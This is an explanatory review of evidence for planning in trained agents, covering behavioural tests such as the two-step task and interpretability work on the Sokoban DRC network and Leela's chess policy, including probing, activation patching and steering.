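These results make memorised solutions unlikely, but general rules would also work on new levels. The rule "never push a box into a corner that has no target" applies in every layout and with any number of boxes. A network can learn such a rule from relatively few levels, particularly a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every square. Levels with seven boxes may need few rules beyond those needed for four boxes on the same grid.

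The comparison between the two networks is also hard to interpret. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters and does about three times as much computation, so it can represent more complicated rules as well as longer plans. It also generalised better when Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert, so its advantage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Repeating the same layers within a move was not essential either. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per move, eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times per move.

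### Foraging in a large world

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, where the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window of a 96 × 96 grid. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Patches of food run out and refill slowly, so it has to leave them and come back. Every episode takes place in a new arena.

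The reward depends on health, food, water and energy, each compared with half its maximum. The agents used a recurrent network with 512 units, trained by PPO for 3 billion steps without a planner or a world model. Most were also trained to predict their position relative to where they started.

At the start of an episode, trained agents explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they travelled more directly between patches they had already found. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time.

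Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents to predict from a patch's history whether an agent would return to it. The strongest predictors were the time since the last visit (a coefficient of −0.598) and the number of cows seen there (0.531), so agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and that had contained plenty of food. Other effects, such as avoiding patches with many predators, had coefficients below 0.1 in size. The pseudo-R² was 0.12, so patch history explained only a modest part of the choices.

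A rule such as "return to the last good patch" would produce the same main effects without any prediction. The regression also leaves out distance, and a recently visited patch is likely to be nearby. Some of the apparent preference for recent patches may therefore be a preference for short trips.

The neural evidence came from a linear decoder that predicted the agent's future position from the network's activity. It predicted positions up to 50–100 steps ahead better than a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. An agent needs roughly that many steps to walk straight across the arena. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this result a strong indicator of planning.

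That interpretation goes too far, because an agent that walks steadily east, or regularly returns to its starting point, has a partly predictable future position whether or not it plans. Also, when the agents were trained without the second objective, the decoder did no better than chance, yet their movement patterns changed little and their performance fell only in large arenas. Either most of the behaviour did not need the information the decoder had been reading, or the network stored it in a form a linear decoder could not read.

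According to the same article, behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning, because an agent moving towards food could be planning a route, deciding moment by moment from memory, or following a simple heuristic.

### Changing the value of an outcome

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals and developed tests that separate planning from habit more directly. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the classic one, outcome devaluation:

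1. An animal learns to press a left lever for one flavour of food and a right lever for another.
2. In a different place, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness.
3. The animal gets access to both levers again, but neither delivers any food.

An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the spoiled food at once. An animal that relies on stored values for the levers will show no preference, because pressing the lever has never made it ill. Experimenters withhold food in the last step so that the animal can't learn the lever's new value by trying it. Animals often pass this test early in training but can fail it after long practice.

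Testing a reinforcement learning agent this way requires a change in the outcome's value that the agent can learn about without repeating the action. Giving a goal-conditioned policy a new goal isn't enough, because a lookup table with an entry for every goal would also change direction immediately.

### The two-step task

Devaluation usually provides one informative test per subject. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which repeats a similar test on every trial. The subject first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a with probability 0.7 and to state b with probability 0.3, while B does the reverse. The subject then makes a second choice, which earns money with a probability that changes slowly.

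The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose the subject chooses A, unexpectedly lands in b, and wins. A subject who only repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, but one who knows the transition probabilities should switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to b.

The calculation is simple if each state offers only one option. Let V(a) and V(b) both start at 0.5, and let each result move the relevant estimate halfway towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A model-based learner computes

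Q(A) = 0.7 V(a) + 0.3 V(b) and Q(B) = 0.3 V(a) + 0.7 V(b).

After a win in b, V(b) is 0.75, so Q(A) is 0.575 and Q(B) is 0.675. A model-free learner raises the value of A itself from 0.5 to 0.75, whichever state it reached. The table lists all four cases after a choice of A.

| State reached | Result | Model-based values of A and B | Model-based choice | Model-free values of A and B | Model-free choice |
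|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (common) | Win | 0.675, 0.575 | A | 0.75, 0.50 | A |
| a (common) | Loss | 0.325, 0.425 | B | 0.25, 0.50 | B |
| b (rare) | Win | 0.575, 0.675 | B | 0.75, 0.50 | A |
| b (rare) | Loss | 0.425, 0.325 | A | 0.25, 0.50 | B |

Model-free and model-based learners agree after common transitions and disagree after rare ones, so researchers measure how often a subject repeats its first choice in each case. A model-free learner should respond only to the result, while a model-based learner should reverse its response after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found both patterns. In their fitted model, the median person's weights were 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

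### A recurrent network takes the test

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) tested a recurrent network, trained by a model-free method, on a version of this task. The transition probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. One second-step state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, with the roles assigned at random in each episode. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it could adapt within an episode only through its memory.

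The network's choices showed the full model-based pattern. (The paper gives the move from the second action to the third state as an example of a rare transition, but it is common under the paper's own probabilities.) The researchers suspected that the network was a model-free system with a suitable internal description of the situation, and did not conclude that it planned. Akam and colleagues had analysed this possibility the year before.

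A table with four entries could produce this behaviour. After a win, the agent chooses the action that usually leads to the state where it won. After a loss, it chooses the action that usually leads to the other state. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the agent could learn this rule in training and never need to change it. With payouts of 0.9 and 0.1, the rule picks the better first action 90% of the time. That action wins with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the other wins with probability 0.30. The rule therefore wins 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 66% of trials, close to the 70% an agent with perfect knowledge would win.

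### Three ways to imitate planning

Akam and colleagues showed that model-free behaviour can sometimes depend on the transition as well as the reward. This contradicts the standard view, given in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, a study of people, that such behaviour responds only to reward, regardless of the transition. Their simulation used a simplified task with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and payouts that alternated between 0.8 and 0.2 every 50 trials.

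A statistical bias made even the ordinary model-free learner appear to respond to transitions in this task. When the learner strongly favours one action, that action is usually correct, and correct actions produce certain kinds of trial more often. For example, a loss after a rare transition follows 16% of correct choices but only 4% of incorrect ones. Such trials therefore tend to come from periods when the learner already preferred its choice and was likely to repeat it. The bias disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a predictor to the analysis for whether the choice was correct.

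That correction doesn't distinguish the four-entry table from a planner, because both respond to transitions in the same way. But the table uses only the most recent trial, while a model-based learner is also influenced by earlier ones, so an analysis that includes several past trials can tell them apart.

The third imitator is harder to detect. It uses all past results to estimate which state currently gives more reward, then applies a fixed rule to that estimate to choose an action. It never predicts where an action will lead. It behaved very similarly to the model-based learner and was rewarded about as often. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting both models to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials per agent and knew the exact form of each model.

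Changing the task to reward planning more can also help agents that only imitate planning. In the original task, planning made little difference. The model-based learner won 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner 55.8%, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage to planning in its simulations. Larger differences between good and bad options give an agent a reason to plan, but they also make the location of the last reward a better guide to the next action.

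Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a neuroscience study, used this design. A fixed rule that maps the reward's location to an action fails after each reversal. A more elaborate rule could still succeed if it tracked both the better state and the current transitions, and chose the best action for each of the four combinations. A network trained for billions of steps could plausibly learn such a rule.

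### What behaviour can settle

Behavioural tests can rule out particular alternatives to planning. The benefit from waiting rules out a policy that reacts only to the current observation, and the influence of earlier trials rules out the four-entry table. The tests are most informative when researchers specify the alternative in advance and find a situation where it would produce different behaviour from planning.

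Behavioural signs cannot rule out every alternative to planning. A table of responses to every possible history would soon become implausibly large, as it did for the maze with 20 doors. But the third imitator does not need such a table, because it compresses the whole history into one estimate.

Failing a behavioural test also doesn't settle whether an agent plans. Akam and colleagues note that choices that look model-free in the two-step task may come from planning over whole sequences of actions. An agent might also have too little time to finish planning. Bush and colleagues had to examine the DRC's internal activations to find out whether it forms and evaluates plans or relies on complex learned heuristics.

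## Evidence from inside Sokoban and chess networks

If a network plans, its plans must be somewhere in its activations, the numbers each layer produces for later layers to use. Researchers have looked for such plans in the DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, and in the policy network of the chess engine Leela. Both networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, which makes a planned move much easier to find.

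### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights on examples with known answers, such as moves that the agent went on to make, and leave the network itself unchanged.

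An accurate probe may have learned to compute the moves itself from a plain description of the board. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. Even if the network does represent its future moves, that representation may not affect what it does. The DRC, for example, also learns to predict its future reward. A network like this could track its remaining route only to count the steps left, and choose its moves by separate rules. A probe could then decode the route, but erasing the route would change only the predicted reward.

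Researchers therefore also change activations to see how the network's choices change. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then copy a few activations from the altered run into the original one. If the network's choice changes, those activations carried information that the choice depended on. Ablation, a simpler method, sets activations or connections to zero. In steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the activations to push them towards a particular meaning, such as "go left here".

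All these interventions need a control, because a large enough change anywhere can disrupt a network. The usual controls are a random change of the same size or the same change in a different place.

### Probing the DRC for routes

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in three steps that correspond to their three conditions for planning. They probed for concepts that a planner could use, watched how the decoded plans developed, and altered the plans to see whether behaviour followed. They chose two concepts, which apply to each square of the board:

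- The approach direction records whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which side it will do so next.
- The push direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, which way the next push will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after a level had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Each layer of their DRC stores 32 numbers per square, so a probe that reads one square has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to memorise much.

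Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score because accuracy would be misleading when the correct label for most squares is "never". For each of the five labels, the F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro score averages the five results. If 90% of squares were labelled "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 score of only about 0.19 out of 1.

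Probes that read the network's memory had far higher F1 scores than baseline probes that read the raw observation, for both concepts and in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input barely improved their scores, though it helped the baseline considerably. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its memory.

The observation baseline is weak, however. A box's route depends on walls and targets all over the board, and the baseline receives at most a 3 × 3 patch. Beating it shows that the DRC has combined information from further away into a prediction of its own behaviour, but a learned rule that uses the whole board could do that too.

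### Watching a plan change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could then follow these routes through the three rounds of computation the network performs before each move.

In one level, the network first represented a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. Over the next few rounds, the route changed to a longer one that avoided this problem. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. By the fifth round, the other box had a route to a different target. Routes also grew piece by piece, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several could grow in the same round.

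The network even formed routes in levels without an agent, although there were no such levels in its training. This suggests a general process that connects boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the routes later disappeared for unknown reasons.

These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often the network revises a bad plan. For a broader test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds. The probes' F1 scores rose over those rounds. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan getting better, but the scores measure only how well the decoded plan matches what the agent eventually did, so they would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. Their interpretation is more plausible because extra time also helps the agent solve more levels.

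Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million and found that the F1 scores correlated strongly with the number of extra levels the agent solved when given extra computation time. Many things improve early in training, so this correlation is only modest evidence that one ability depends on the other.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution, in which the agent normally takes the short one. In one type of level the agent had two possible paths, and in the other a box did. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected each to produce eight versions, for 200 per type.

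To steer the agent, they reused the probe's own weights. If w_k is the list of weights for the answer "never", then adding it to the activations at a square,

g′ = g + w_k,

pushes the network towards representing that the agent will never go there. They did this along the short route and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

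| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe weights did better than the random vectors in every case, so the activations that the probes read influence the agent's route. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can divert the agent from it. Their results also varied greatly, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. The evidence is weakest for box paths in layer 1, where the probe weights beat the random vectors by only about 25 points.

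The intervention supplied only the first step of the long route, and the network completed the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. The directions therefore work together as a plan, but the experiment does not show how the network finds a new route when the old one is closed.

### How the network builds and abandons a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answer much of that question by examining the weights of a DRC they had trained. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 store future movements. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They named these path channels, which can be read without a probe.

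To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let each channel recompute its values from the current board. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. The agent therefore relies on plans carried over from one step to the next.

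The network extends the routes using kernels, which are small grids of weights that update each square based on its neighbours. In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 6, so the box needs a push to the right on squares 1 to 5.

1. The network detects the box and the target and activates the "right" channel at square 1 and square 5.
2. The kernels extend the route by one square from each end, to squares 2 and 4.
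3. At the next update, both ends reach square 3, and the route is complete.

Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the kernels that extend routes straight, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight. Negative values at walls and targets keep routes from growing past them.

The same kernels can also erase a route that leads to a dead end. If square 4 is a wall, the network places a negative value at square 3, because pushing right from there is impossible. The kernels then carry the negative value back to squares 2 and 1, which lets another route replace this one. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference presentation of this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the negative values in one example, and the agent ignored the wall.

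If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two such channels in a level with equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

Knowing the mechanism made it possible to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are fairly short. Multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4 made long routes more stable, and the agent could then solve a 40 × 40 level. This kind of extension would not be possible if the network had only memorised a list of routes.

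### Does the DRC evaluate its plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the kernels as part of a learned model of the environment because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The negative values mark moves that would fail. This fits Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, at least for whether a route is possible.

The network does not appear to compare the rewards that its routes would earn. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the activations in the path channels do not reflect length. The agent usually takes short routes because they take fewer updates to connect, and the network tends to settle on the first route it completes. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Someone who thinks planning requires comparing outcomes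 could reasonably call this process a very good method of drawing routes rather than planning.

They go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, which a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues defines as a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Researchers worry that such a model's goal could differ from the one it was trained on. In the DRC the difference is harmless, since the activations leave out only the penalty for each step.

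Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise probes for finding "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tested this on 10,000 moves by trying to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. For box movements, using probes worked almost as often as changing the path channels (82.5% of cases against 86.3%). For the agent's own movements, probes worked in only 20.7% of cases, against 53.2% for the path channels. The criticism is fair for the agent's path but too strong for boxes, and it does not invalidate the successful steering by Bush and colleagues.

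The highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from two groups of channels that hold only the agent's next action. Controlling an agent's behaviour is therefore not evidence that researchers have found its plan, because the easiest place to intervene is just before the output, after any planning has finished.

### AI agents repeat the investigation

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could make the same discoveries about the DRC as Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung first divided those findings into 11 items. They then used Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other. The agents received the trained DRC, the game, and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They had no internet access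 and did not see the earlier findings.

Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings:

| Type of finding | Number | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| What probes can read | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Effects of interventions | 3 | 60.5% |

They did not discover that routes grow both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They were good at finding suitable concepts to probe, but often had trouble using them to steer the agent or explain how it plans. Four other set-ups, built on two other research systems, recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings.

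The result is a partial replication. It suggests that the probing findings don't depend on a lucky choice by the original researchers, because agents given only the question and the network arrived at similar concepts. The replication is not fully independent, since Chung is an author of both papers and the agents studied the original network instead of a new one. The language models behind the agents may also have seen the 2025 paper in training. Du and Chung acknowledge this, but point out that the other systems used the same models and recovered little, and that a finding counted only if the agents supported it with experiments.

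### Looking two moves ahead in chess

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, compared with the DRC's 1.28 million. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines this network without the search Leela normally uses. The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

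In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the checkmate, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

The researchers tested this by patching one square at a time. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. This focused the test on what Leela was doing beyond simple pattern recognition. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move.

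Patching the square where the third move would land, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In late layers, the square where the first move lands became the most important instead, which suggests that information had moved there from the third move's square.

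Part of this transfer happens in the 12th attention head of the 12th layer, which often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single connection between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

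Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. In the example, the researchers would stop the heads for rook moves from passing on information about what a rook could do from its new square. Blocking such information for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to use both the identity of the future move and what that move would achieve.

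A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe received the first move's landing square as input, and high accuracy was possible because the selected puzzles each had one best line and Leela had solved them all. The causal tests make the probe result convincing.

These results come from a small set of positions deliberately chosen to be unusual. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The experiments also examined only the best line of play, so they did not show whether the network compares alternatives.

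### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes read the seventh move more accurately from the trained network than from a random one, but their accuracy was low. Cruz suggests that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

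The effect depended heavily on where the pieces landed. The fifth move mattered a lot if the opponent's previous reply had captured the piece that had just moved, but very little if that reply had landed on the fifth move's destination square. The same patterns held for the third move, and the head that transfers information from the third move also transferred it from later moves. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths, but the mechanism works much better in some situations than in others. Different heads also appeared to matter for lines that end in checkmate and lines that do not.

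Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two lines of play, A and B, that the network rated about equally. Patching the third move's square in line B often made the network more likely to start line A, and vice versa. This would make sense if the network's choice depends on later moves in both lines. It is some evidence that the network compares plans, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line.

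Probes can read information from a network without showing that the network uses it, as with the opponent's replies. Probes found information about where the second and fourth moves would land, but when those were separate squares, patching them had no significant direct effect. The network might use this information in a way that patching one square cannot detect, or it might not use it at all. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot determine whether the network truly plans or recognises sophisticated patterns.

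### Right moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela has the right move but the final output does not. They call these forgotten puzzles. To find them, they switched off the contributions of the later layers and read off the move that the network would have chosen at each stage. The same selection criteria, taken from the earlier chess study, gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

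Repeating the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles gave similar results. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the connection that carries information from the third move lowered this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was making the correct move more likely, but something else outweighed it.

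A preference for safe play appears to make the network abandon correct moves it found in earlier layers. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles, and the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of the chess program Stockfish to measure what each layer favoured. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. The switch came very late, since the network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before its last processing step.

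To test the explanation, they found the direction in the activations that makes the policy favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered layer 13's activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes were much less effective.

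The steering result supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the network was only recovering answers it had already computed. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or attacks, so a more aggressive network should solve more puzzles even if it doesn't use look-ahead any better. With the same intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier answer to recover.

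In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead changed the move probabilities but not the move chosen. A plan's influence on behaviour, the third condition set by Bush and colleagues, is therefore a matter of degree.

### Why search still helps

Leela's policy combines look-ahead with general preferences in a single pass, and nothing checks the result afterwards. If the policy prefers a quiet move to a winning sacrifice, an added search can correct it by evaluating the position after the sacrifice, where the high value can outweigh that preference.

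The policy's preference still affects how long the search takes to try a move. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 0.80 and a value of 0.2, and a winning sacrifice has a probability of 0.06 and a value of 0.9. Assume that the search ignores all other moves and gives untried moves a value of 0. With AlphaGo Zero's selection formula and c = 1.25, the search tries the sacrifice after 27 simulations. If the last layers had cut the sacrifice's probability to 0.01, the search would try it after 400.

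Sandmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the real engine. The engine recovered forgotten puzzles when given enough simulations, but it needed more simulations with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's. The final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved. A preference for safety is presumably useful in most ordinary positions, which would explain why training produced it.

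### What these methods can miss

These studies cover few networks. Bush and colleagues report further evidence from DRCs of other sizes, a Sokoban network without memory, and preliminary probes in a version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more DRCs, all with the same architecture and game. In chess, Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they ran their causal tests only on the network that the earlier look-ahead study had used.

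Probing also requires researchers to decide in advance what a plan might consist of. The push-direction concept, for example, records only the next push from each square, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, it omits the second crossing. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate long-term channels that store these later moves. They identified them by inspecting all 96 channels, 21 of which they could not interpret.

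Plans could take forms that researchers do not expect. A network might represent a subgoal such as "clear the corridor first" without representing any particular push, or it might spread a plan over many activations in a way that a linear probe cannot read. A probe that finds nothing therefore does not show that a network has no plans.

The problem is probably worse outside board games. In the DRC and Leela, researchers could guess that information about a square would be stored in the activations for that square. The policies that control a simulated ant or humanoid usually receive a list of positions, angles and speeds, and their activations contain no map of the maze to search. A researcher would have to guess both what the plan looks like and where to find it.
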